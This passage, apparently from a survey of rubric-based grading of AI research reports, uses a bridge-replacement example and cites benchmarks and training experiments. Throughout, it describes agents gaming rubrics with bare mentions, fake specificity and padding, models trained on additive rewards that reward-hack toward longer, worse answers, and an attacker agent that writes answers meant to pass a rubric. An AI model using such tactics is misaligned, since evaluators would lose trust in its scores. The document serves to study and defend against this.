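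|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | Yes | No | No |
| General passage | Yes | No | No |
| Pier passage | No | Yes | Yes, if the budget includes the £200,000 for rock |
| Ferry line | Yes | No | No |

The ferry line gets the same results as the two bare mentions, even though it is a good way to handle a minor alternative. A grader should therefore first check whether the passage dismisses an element for a stated reason, and run the tests only if it does not.

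When asking whether a passage would fit another report, the grader should pick the most similar subject it can think of. The general passage mentions a river, so it would look out of place in a report on school mergers, but it would fit a report on any other river bridge. Evaluators have tried related checks. *Don't Stop Early* gives a low score to reports for sales staff that lack details specific to the customer. Xie and colleagues have a model list the facts that a good report should contain, and tell it to leave out statements such as "Further research is needed". If the fact is that Germany has a dual-track recycling system, a report that credits "developed countries" with mature systems gets half a mark, which the final score doesn't count. However, Xie and colleagues also instruct the grader to favour passing a fact when in doubt.

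An agent can fake specificity by adding a name and a date to an empty sentence. To catch this, the grader could cross out names, dates and figures and then ask the question again. Without its numbers, the pier passage still explains that the foundation will reach its limit before the new bridge opens, while a generic sentence stripped of its company and date is still generic.

The deletion test is harder to judge because the grader has to imagine a different report. It is more practical to remove the passage, give the rest to a second grader and ask which recommendations no longer have a reason. *RubricAtlas* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both deleted passages, but they measured the change in the grade, not whether the recommendations still had support. The test can also fail a good passage if the report makes the same point elsewhere. An agent could pass it with an empty passage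 on risks by adding an equally empty recommendation, such as "Because of these risks, the council should appoint a risk manager." Removing the passage would leave that recommendation without a reason, but the passage and recommendation would fit almost any project, so they should fail the first question.

Some of the items that Han and colleagues use to grade reports are close to the test of later use. They require the conclusion to draw together what the body has established and to introduce no new claims or evidence. These items check the conclusion against the body, whereas the test of later use starts with a passage and checks whether later sections use it. The easiest way to fake later use is a cross-reference like "As noted above, the project carries risks." The grader should therefore check that the later section uses the passage for something, such as a figure in the budget or a date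 in the timetable, and doesn't just remind the reader that the passage exists.

### Why finer criteria were not enough

Han and colleagues divide the 101 items in their benchmark, DEER, into 66 on coverage and 35 on quality. A coverage item checks whether every required component is present and fully addressed. A quality item measures only how well the report handles what it contains. Several items resemble those on the council's list. One coverage item requires a report to discuss side effects or limitations, and another requires it to include the views of several stakeholders. A matching quality item requires it to analyse each effect in adequate detail, with data, evidence or clear reasoning. All three apply only "where essential".

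This division can help with diagnosis. Low coverage points to omissions, while high coverage with low quality suggests that the report mentions elements without dealing with them properly. But the benchmark then averages the two for each criterion:

$$S(c) = \frac{\bar{C} + \bar{Q}}{2}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $\bar{Q}$ are the average scores for the coverage and quality items of criterion $c$, each from 1 to 10. A passage with 8 for coverage and 2 for quality scores 5, the same as a passage with 5 for both. The formula also leaves out any item that the grader marks as not applicable. If a grader decided that a single sentence on risks could not be judged for quality, the criterion's score would be based on coverage alone. The benchmark's scoring bands offer some protection, because a report that treats most requirements "only superficially" should get 1 or 2 for coverage as well.

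Han and colleagues tested which grading instructions make AI graders agree most with experts, using 45 reports, three on each of 15 tasks. Two specialists in the subject rated each report's overall quality from 1 to 5, spending about an hour and a half on each rating. Five AI models then graded the same reports under four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. The correlations are calculated across the three reports on each task, then averaged over tasks and graders. The third column gives the share of pairs that the AI grader and the experts put in the same order. The last column measures agreement among the five AI graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

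| Instructions to the AI grader | Correlation with experts | Pairs in the same order | Agreement among AI graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one overall grade | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Grade broad dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Grade fine-grained items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Grade fine-grained items, with experts' notes on the task | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |

For comparison, the two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81, and they put 79% of pairs in the same order.

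Splitting the broad dimensions into fine-grained items showed no sign of bringing the graders closer to the experts, though the differences among the first three correlations are too small to mean much with only three reports per task. Agreement clearly improved when the graders had the experts' notes as well as the items, but the correlation was only 0.63 when they had the notes without the items.

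One possible reason is that splitting a request can remove the demand for analysis. Xie and colleagues have a model turn each research request into 8 to 15 short yes-or-no requirements. They instruct it to split "Analyze aspects A, B, and C" into "Mention A", "Mention B" and "Mention C". This would turn the council's request to "analyse the costs, risks and alternatives" into three checks that each item is mentioned. They partly make up for this by instructing the grader to fail anything that a report mentions only briefly or superficially, but they leave the grader to decide what would be enough.

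The experts' notes, by contrast, list what a good report on the particular task must contain. One task concerns value iteration, a method that finds the best course of action by repeatedly improving an estimate. The request includes "open questions or limitations", which an agent could cover with a generic paragraph. The notes list the limitations that matter, such as problems with infinitely many states, and require the report to base each one on its earlier analysis. They also require at least one case in which the method fails to converge at the expected rate, with an explanation of what the failure shows.

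An engineer could write a similar note for the council without having seen the divers' survey:

> A report on an old river bridge should give the condition of the foundations, estimate when they will become unsafe, and compare that date with the opening date of a new bridge.

A grader using this note would fail the report that analyses lost trade but ignores the pier. The note doesn't reveal the answer, because it would be just as useful if the foundations turned out to be sound.

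The experts in this comparison rated overall quality and did not look for bare mentions. The notes may have helped mostly by supplying facts that the graders lacked, which would also help them judge errors and omissions. The result is therefore good evidence for adding a specialist's notes to a rubric, but only indirect evidence that such notes stop bare mentions from passing.

### Scales that measure depth

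An evaluator can give the whole report a separate mark for depth instead of rewriting each criterion. Xie and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and tell the grader to be harsh. A report that "just lists facts" gets a 1 or 2, one that covers the main points with shallow analysis gets a 6, and one that explores several factors with some sophisticated reasoning gets an 8.

This scale is worded so loosely that a report written entirely like the general passage about the bridge could get a 2 for listing things without analysing them, or a 6 for covering the main points. A thorough report on only the pier might lose marks for leaving out other factors, so the depth score partly measures coverage. The same instructions also include a general scale on which "superficial analysis" earns a 5.

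Eight models wrote reports for this benchmark from collections of web pages, and their average depth scores ranged from 58 to 72 out of 100. When the researchers added more misleading and irrelevant pages to the collections, the reports contained fewer of the required facts. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of required facts from the web pages fell from 55.3% to 41.8%, but the depth score rose slightly, from 70.7 to 72.0. The scale may be measuring analysis separately from coverage, or the grader may have failed to detect that the analysis lacked important evidence.

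*CogGen* defines depth more precisely, with a score that rewards causal explanation over "fact stacking". An AI grader compares each report with a reference report, and a score of 0.5 means the two are equal. On 40 topics from the website Our World in Data, reports from the paper's system scored 0.58 for depth against reports by professional analysts. *CogGen* attributes this to broader causal context and more background, which made the reports denser in information.

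That explanation shows how an agent could raise the score without analysing the case. The agent could add a paragraph on how fast-flowing water digs gravel out from around a pier and why this weakens the foundation. The paragraph would be causal, correct and informative, but it would be true of any river bridge, and the council would not learn from it how long its own pier will last.

Graders also differed on which reports were deeper. *CogGen* compares several systems with Google's research agent on 20 requests. GPT-5 rated one of these systems, WriteHere, slightly below Google's agent for depth (0.49), but Doubao-Seed-1.6 (0.54) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.56) rated it above Google's.

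More detailed descriptions of each mark may help a little. When Han and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands from their ten-point scale, the correlation with experts fell only from 0.73 to 0.72, though agreement on the order of reports fell more clearly, from 84% to 80% of pairs. A depth score can show the council that a report is shallow, but not which of the six elements lacks substance, so the council still needs a criterion for each element.

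### Attacking a criterion before using it

Each version of the criterion in this section's first table was tested by looking for a weak passage that would pass. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar search for whole rubrics. One AI agent, the attacker, writes an answer meant to get full marks under the rubric without doing the task properly. A separate AI grader, the verifier, checks that the answer meets every criterion. A third agent then judges whether the supposed fault is present and serious.

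If the attack succeeds, another agent rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing agent finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. A report made of six general passages could be a successful attack on the council's original rubric.

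The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The pairs came from nine sets of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, safety and general chat. The better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time with repaired rubrics, 74.0% with the best competing method, and 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question.

The repaired rubrics were hardly longer (on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. This fits the results from DEER, where a longer list alone did not help.

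Writing out the bad answer mattered. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair, and on a set of difficult chat questions it fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that revising a rubric to fix an unconfirmed fault can make it penalise good answers. When the system wrote answers that met the rubric but did not deliberately make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%. Before using a criterion, the council could have someone write the emptiest passage that meets it and show that passage to the grader.

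Repaired rubrics also gave better results in training. The researchers trained three small models on about 2,000 user requests. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had a win rate on AlpacaEval of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on repaired ones. These figures are adjusted for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

None of these tests involved research reports. The system also depends on AI agents to recognise serious faults, and the judging agent's mistakes can end up in the rubric. In the main experiment, the same model played every role except the verifier, so the attacker and the judge may have had the same blind spots. An attacker could easily discover that a general passage meets the council's criterion, but it would be much less likely to discover that a report can meet it without discussing the foundations,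 unless it knew enough about bridges to see why they matter.

### Can models write good criteria themselves?

Expert notes are expensive, so the council might prefer to have a model write the whole rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers chosen because they are hard to judge. In many of them, the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident than the better one.

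Each pair of answers comes with a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items written by people. Two annotators independently wrote versions of the rubric from the request alone, so that they could not tailor the items to either answer. A senior reviewer merged the two versions and kept only the items that both supported.

AI graders were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. They chose the better answer about 58% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and their accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with human rubrics. More computing effort improved their accuracy with the human rubrics but helped little with their own.

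According to Zhang and colleagues, models handle explicit instructions well but miss requirements that people take for granted. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly visitors implies rest stops and routes without steps. The question "Should the town replace the bridge?" implies that the old bridge has to stay safe until the new one opens. A model that overlooked this would write a criterion about construction risks and leave out the pier.

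The size of this gap depends on the selection of difficult pairs, and the graders included older models such as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models write better rubrics for some kinds of question. Yang and colleagues had different models write rubrics directly from the questions on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4.1's rubrics led to the correct choice 61.5% of the time, and GLM-5.1's did so 85.4% of the time. On the difficult chat questions, however, GLM-5.1's rubrics did slightly worse than GPT-4.1's (72.6% compared with 75.7%). A strong model can often solve a mathematics problem and put the answer in the rubric, but it cannot do that for the council's question, so the chat result is probably the better guide.

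It would make sense for a model to draft the rubric and test it for weaknesses, and for an engineer to add what the model missed. The engineer could then focus on the few lines that require knowledge of bridges.

### What stricter criteria cost

The most obvious drawback is the expert time the notes take. For DEER, one specialist wrote the notes for each task and another from the same field reviewed them. Grading a report with the finished rubric and notes cost about $0.50 to $1 in AI fees, including checking its sources. The council would need its engineer once, before the agent starts, and could use the notes for every draft. That is a small effort for a decision about a bridge, but hard to justify for a two-page briefing that nobody will act on.

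Stricter criteria can also make graders less consistent. "Does the report say what the risks mean for the recommendation?" requires more judgement than "Does the report discuss risks?" In the comparison with experts, agreement among the AI graders was 0.46 when they gave one grade, 0.33 when they graded fine-grained items, and 0.55 when they graded those items with the notes. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from graders deciding for themselves what a good answer contains.

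Demanding depth also risks encouraging an agent to write at length about everything. In DEER, the correlation between length and quality scores was −0.02 across 800 reports and close to zero for most individual tasks. But the agents had not trained on DEER's items or seen them, so the result doesn't show what they would do if depth earned points.

The permission to dismiss an immaterial element in one sentence should limit such padding. Leave aside the recommendation itself and suppose that three of the other five elements need analysis and two do not. As in the earlier example, an analysis takes eight sentences and passes 95% of the time. A strict grader passes 90% of justified dismissals and 10% of unjustified ones, while a lenient grader passes 90% of both. (These rates are assumptions.)

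| Plan | Sentences | Expected score, strict grader | Expected score, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse all five | 40 | 95% | 95% |
| Analyse three, dismiss two | 26 | 93% | 93% |
| Dismiss all five | 5 | 42% | 90% |

Writing 14 more sentences about the two minor elements raises the score by only 2 percentage points with either grader, so there is little reason to pad. But the lenient grader scores five sentences that dismiss everything almost as high as a proper report.

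The engineer's notes could also list the elements that the report may not dismiss without specific evidence, starting with the foundations. A report that called the pier immaterial would then fail unless it cited an inspection, and the council could ask to see the inspection record.

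## How should separate verdicts be combined into one score?

Suppose the bridge report analyses five of its six elements thoroughly but deals with risks in one empty sentence. A strict grader using the improved criterion fails that sentence, but if the council weights the verdicts equally, the report still scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. Rewording the criterion cannot prevent this, because the grader has made no mistake. The council has to change the rule that turns the verdicts into a score.

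The table shows how several rules score this report and one with six bare mentions. The scores assume a strict grader who fails a bare mention if the only options are yes and no, and otherwise gives it the lowest level above zero.

| Rule | Six bare mentions | Five elements addressed, risks only mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, added up | 0% | 83% |
| Three levels, added up | 50% | 92% |
| Five levels, added up | 25% | 88% |
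| Two groups of three, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 0% | 50% |
| Yes or no, added up, but at most 60% if risks fail | 0% | 60% |

The empty sentence on risks lowers the score substantially only under the last two rules. If a grader gave every mention full marks, every cell would be 100%.

### Graded levels

Scoring in levels lets the grader give a bare mention partial credit. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) scores research answers from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present), with 1 meaning "minimally present". In the earlier example with 24 sentences, turning a mention into analysis added about 0.036 of a criterion per sentence. If a mention reliably earns 1 out of 4 and an analysis 4 out of 4, the same work adds about 0.107 per sentence. The writer would still mention everything first, since a mention earns 0.25 for a single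 sentence, but the reward per sentence for adding analysis would be about three times as large.

Partial credit can also favour bare mentions, because a three-level grader may give half marks to a mention that would get nothing from a strict yes-or-no grader. When Sharma and colleagues removed the half credit for partly satisfied criteria, scores fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, to 61.5% for Google's agent, 59.7% for OpenAI's and 48.7% for Perplexity's. The ranking stayed the same. Since these criteria had earned half their weight, they carried about 12% to 16% of the available weight, after subtracting penalties.

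Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents better, because AI graders agreed with people much less when a middle verdict was available. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since the two-level version merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" and so removed every disagreement between those two verdicts. The council can let the grader record three levels but count only the top one, as *DRBench Pro* does. The middle verdicts then show which passages need work without adding to the score.

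*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that continuous scores can also make equally weighted criteria contribute unequally, even if the grader correctly separates good passages from bad ones. Suppose a grader's score for costs rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the report analyses them, but its score for risks rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. Analysing the costs then raises the combined score four times as much as analysing the risks.

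### Groups that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides a rubric into groups and gives credit for a group only if all of its criteria hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the combined weight of the criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ holds and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes a fault, $q_i$ is 1 if the fault is absent. If the verdicts are independent and criterion $i$ passes with probability $p_i$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected score at this rate:

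$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Under an additive score, the rate is always the criterion's own share of the weight, but here it depends on the other criteria in the group. The rate is close to zero if the others will probably fail, and it equals the whole group's weight if they are certain to pass.

Suppose the council puts risks, alternatives and the recommendation in one group, and costs, stakeholders and limitations in another. As before, an element passes with probability 0.7 if it is only mentioned and 0.95 if it is addressed. All three elements in a group then pass with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, if they are only mentioned, and 0.95³, or about 0.86, if they are addressed.

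| Plan | Sentences | Added up | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention all six | 6 | 70% | 34% |
| Address one whole group, omit the other | 24 | 47.5% | 43% |
| Address two in one group, mention the other four | 20 | 78% | 49% |
| Address all six | 48 | 95% | 86% |

Grouping raises the lead of six analyses over six mentions from 25 to 51 percentage points. Three analyses now also beat six bare mentions if all three belong to the same group. If the writer spreads them over both groups and omits the rest, neither group holds and the report scores zero. With only 24 sentences, the mixed plan remains the best, so the writer still has a reason to mention everything.

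Under the non-additive score, how much a report gains from analysing one element depends on how it treats the others. If the report only mentions the alternatives and the recommendation, analysing the risks adds 6 percentage points. If it has already addressed those two elements, the same analysis adds 11. Under the additive score, it adds 4 in both cases.

Grouping doesn't help if the grader passes every mention, because six mentions then score 100% with or without it. If the grader passes 82% of them, the rate for GPT-4o-mini in Fan and Yoon's deletion test, six mentions score 55% when grouped. The calculation also assumes that the grader judges each mention independently. If it instead passes or fails all three mentions in a group together because they share a style, the list's expected score is 70% again. The council should therefore rewrite its criteria before grouping them.

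### Failure clauses and the ProRubric experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method, ProRubric, that goes further than grouping. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The grader reads the paragraph and gives one verdict for the group.

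For the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the 32 criteria become four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. The 59-point group covers recognising an emergency and fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. A writer can offset an ordinary penalty by adding more material, but nothing else in the group can offset a failure clause. The council could write a failure clause for its group on risks, such as "fails if the report recommends a new bridge without saying how the old one will stay safe until the new one opens".

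The researchers first repeated their editing test with the new rewards. Naming a concrete item without analysing it had raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. The same edit changed the reward by −0.3 points when they grouped the original criteria, and by +2.2 points under ProRubric, where the interval included zero. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test had not lowered the additive reward, but it lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points. Deleting the most important recommendation still lowered the ProRubric reward by only 2.2 points.

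They then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward, three times per version. The table gives the average score on the physicians' consensus criteria. The last column shows the result when the rubric also included the general appropriateness criterion described earlier.

| Reward | Score | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | |
| Additive score | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | |
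| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Every alternative beat the additive score by at least 8.5 points, with slightly higher coverage. Without the added criterion, the alternatives differ by at most 2.4 points, which is less than the typical variation between repeated runs of some of them. The experiment supports moving away from separate credit for each criterion, but it does not show which replacement is best. Credit for partly completed groups and the holistic score both worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the additive score led to 29.5, ProRubric to 45.8 and the holistic score to 47.6.

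Removing the failure clauses lowered the average by 2.3 points. The researchers removed only sentences that matched certain phrases, so some failure conditions probably remained, and the result may understate their effect. The added criterion helped more, by 6 to 8 points under all three rules that included it, but part of that gain comes from training for the test.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the ProRubric groups and graded the final answers, which is a weakness in the design. This overlap probably matters little, because the score was 38.1 when another model wrote the groups, compared with 39.8 in the matching run.

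### Why no remedy restored the original level

The paper's explanation is that ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so extra material keeps earning points. Under its weights for the car accident, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points through the other three groups. After training with ProRubric, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

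Adding up the groups cannot be the whole reason. A rubric with a single group has nothing to add up, yet that version scored only 36.9 and its answers were nearly as long. Its problem was that the model often had nothing to learn from a question. Training compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, but with a single group, all eight received the same reward about two thirds of the time.

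The shortage of criteria that penalize unnecessary material may also explain some of the remaining loss, because extra text can help an answer complete a group.

ProRubric came closest to the untrained model's score on the consensus criteria when the researchers also penalised drift from that model. With a small penalty, it scored 48.0 and its answers averaged 4,900 characters, while the additive score with the same penalty reached only 27.9. With a larger penalty, ProRubric scored 53.6, almost as high as the untrained model, but its coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

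Judge models also disagree on whether the ProRubric answers are worse overall. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them over the untrained model's answers by 132 to 64, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers by 162 to 40.

### Why science needed new wording

In science, the researchers measured quality with four general criteria, such as whether an answer adapts to the user's context and avoids repetition. Training with the additive score lowered this measure by 11.2 points. Grouping alone recovered about 3 of these points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. Neither giving one holistic score nor rewriting each criterion without grouping recovered more than 3.2.

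Grouping criteria works in medicine partly because answers no longer earn credit for only naming a required element. The science criteria already required derivations, so there was little such credit to remove. The trained model's science answers got worse mainly because they included correct material that nobody had requested. Grouping the original criteria does not forbid such material, but a rewritten group with a failure clause may.

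Another explanation in the paper is that checking several derivations in a single verdict overburdens the grader. No experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. If the grader's workload is the problem, it would be safer for the council to ask separately whether the report's flood estimate, cost comparison and timetable are sound, and combine the answers afterwards, than to ask for one verdict on all three.

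### Caps and prerequisites

A group treats all its criteria as equally necessary, while a cap applies only to the few criteria that a good report cannot do without. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, lets task writers mark some criteria as blockers. If a run fails one, its score cannot exceed a limit such as 0.60. An all-or-nothing score would have done less to distinguish four of the models, because only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs earned full credit.

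*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is harsher, cutting the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under this rule, a bridge report that half-addressed both the risks and the alternatives would earn nothing. However, *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found no measurable effect from a similar restriction in training on reasoning tasks. If a step scored below 0.5 for logic or factuality, the lower of those two scores replaced its weighted total.

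A more gradual approach is to reduce the credit for one criterion when another that it depends on fails. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of dependency. With a prerequisite, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong. With an activation condition, a criterion applies only in certain cases, so a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should count only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, has a language model map these links for each rubric in advance and adjusts the scores with this formula:

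$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the grader's own score for criterion $i$, and the product covers every criterion $j$ that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition.

Suppose the bridge report recommends laying rock around the pier but gives almost no evidence about the foundation. The grader scores the recommendation 0.9 and the evidence 0.1. If the evidence is a strong prerequisite, the recommendation's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. With additive scoring, the recommendation would still contribute the full 0.9.

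The links work in only one direction. A report that names the pier but draws no conclusion keeps full credit for naming it, because that criterion does not depend on the conclusion. GEAR can therefore reduce credit for an unsupported conclusion, but not for a mention from which no conclusion is drawn. A group containing both criteria would withhold credit in either case.

Lv and colleagues trained two models and tested them on health, writing and legal questions.

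| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Additive score, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria achieved about half of GEAR's gain, and the council could do that without new software. Credit given to criteria despite unmet conditions fell from an average of 0.0922 of the rubric's positive weight under the additive score to 0.0032 under GEAR. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

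The strict rule did worse than simple addition, which seems to contradict the results for grouping. The likely reason is grading error. When human annotators found both the prerequisite and the dependent criterion satisfied, the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit, compared with 65% for GEAR. Under the strict rule, one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite can cancel credit that an answer deserves. In the grouped runs, the grader considered several criteria together and gave one verdict, so errors in separate verdicts did not compound. The two studies also measured different things, because Lv and colleagues used ordinary rubric scores rather than the physicians' consensus criteria.

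### Hiding some criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the additive score but calculates it from a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one recurring criterion then raises the reward only when the subset includes that criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers to separate test questions. The table shows the average score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave late in training.

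| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 60% | 27.7 | |

Hiding 60% of the criteria probably left too few to represent a good answer. Across the three model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0 in medicine, below the unmodified run.

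The science results by type of criterion are the most relevant to bare mentions. With half the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 55.9% of criteria about comparisons, up from 41.9%, and 64.8% of those about limitations, up from 52.4%. Its pass rate on criteria that asked for examples rose less, from 59.5% to 63.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass rates for comparisons and limitations were slightly lower with half the criteria hidden, so it is unclear whether hiding criteria protects analysis in particular. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

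Hiding criteria slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were hidden and 16.4 points when half were hidden. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without hiding criteria, but would need a stronger grader to recognise the peak.

Some rubrics also have several criteria for the same point. In one medical rubric, three criteria give credit for stating that an elbow injury becomes rare in older children. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. Hiding similar criteria as a block raised the stronger grader's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

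None of this changes what a criterion requires. If the council's six criteria only check for topics and three are hidden, a report can still satisfy the other three just by mentioning their topics.

### What the alternatives cost

The training signal weakens as groups get larger. If a model meets each criterion half the time, it meets all the criteria in a group of three about 12% of the time and in a group of eight less than 1% of the time, assuming independence. A model that never completes a group gets no reward for improving part of it. Partial credit within groups avoids this, and it had no measurable downside in the ProRubric experiments.

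Grading also becomes harder, because the grader must keep the whole checklist in mind to give a holistic score, or check several conditions at once to give a group verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong credit most often went to answers that met only one part of a two-part demand, so larger groups may lead to the same error. GEAR avoids this by keeping separate verdicts, but it needs a correct map of the links. Annotators found 91.7% of a sample of its links valid, but they did not check how many links were missing.

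ProRubric also loses some breadth. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many topics, it scored 61.1 and the additive score 62.9, because ProRubric's answers sometimes left out less common methods. A council that wants a complete inventory of its bridges should prefer the additive score.

A combined score is harder to explain than separate verdicts. From a score of 50%, the council can tell that one group failed, but not whether the report neglected the risks or the alternatives. A holistic 6 out of 10 is even less informative. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) grades reports in two layers, with yes-or-no checks for specific content and five broader criteria for experts to judge, but merges both layers into one score from 0 to 100. Publishing the layers separately would show whether a report contained the right items but handled them poorly.

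These drawbacks may not be worth accepting when nobody is training a model. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how it weighted and combined them. No method improved results consistently, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. But it did not test groups of criteria that must all be met, and the answers were not revised in response to their scores. The training experiments are a closer match for an agent that revises its report until the score is high enough.

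The council doesn't need a total score for a single report. It can read the six verdicts and send the report back if the one on risks is a fail. A program that chooses between drafts does need a number. A cap is then the easiest rule to justify, because an agent that reads "60%, because the report does not address the risks" knows what to fix.
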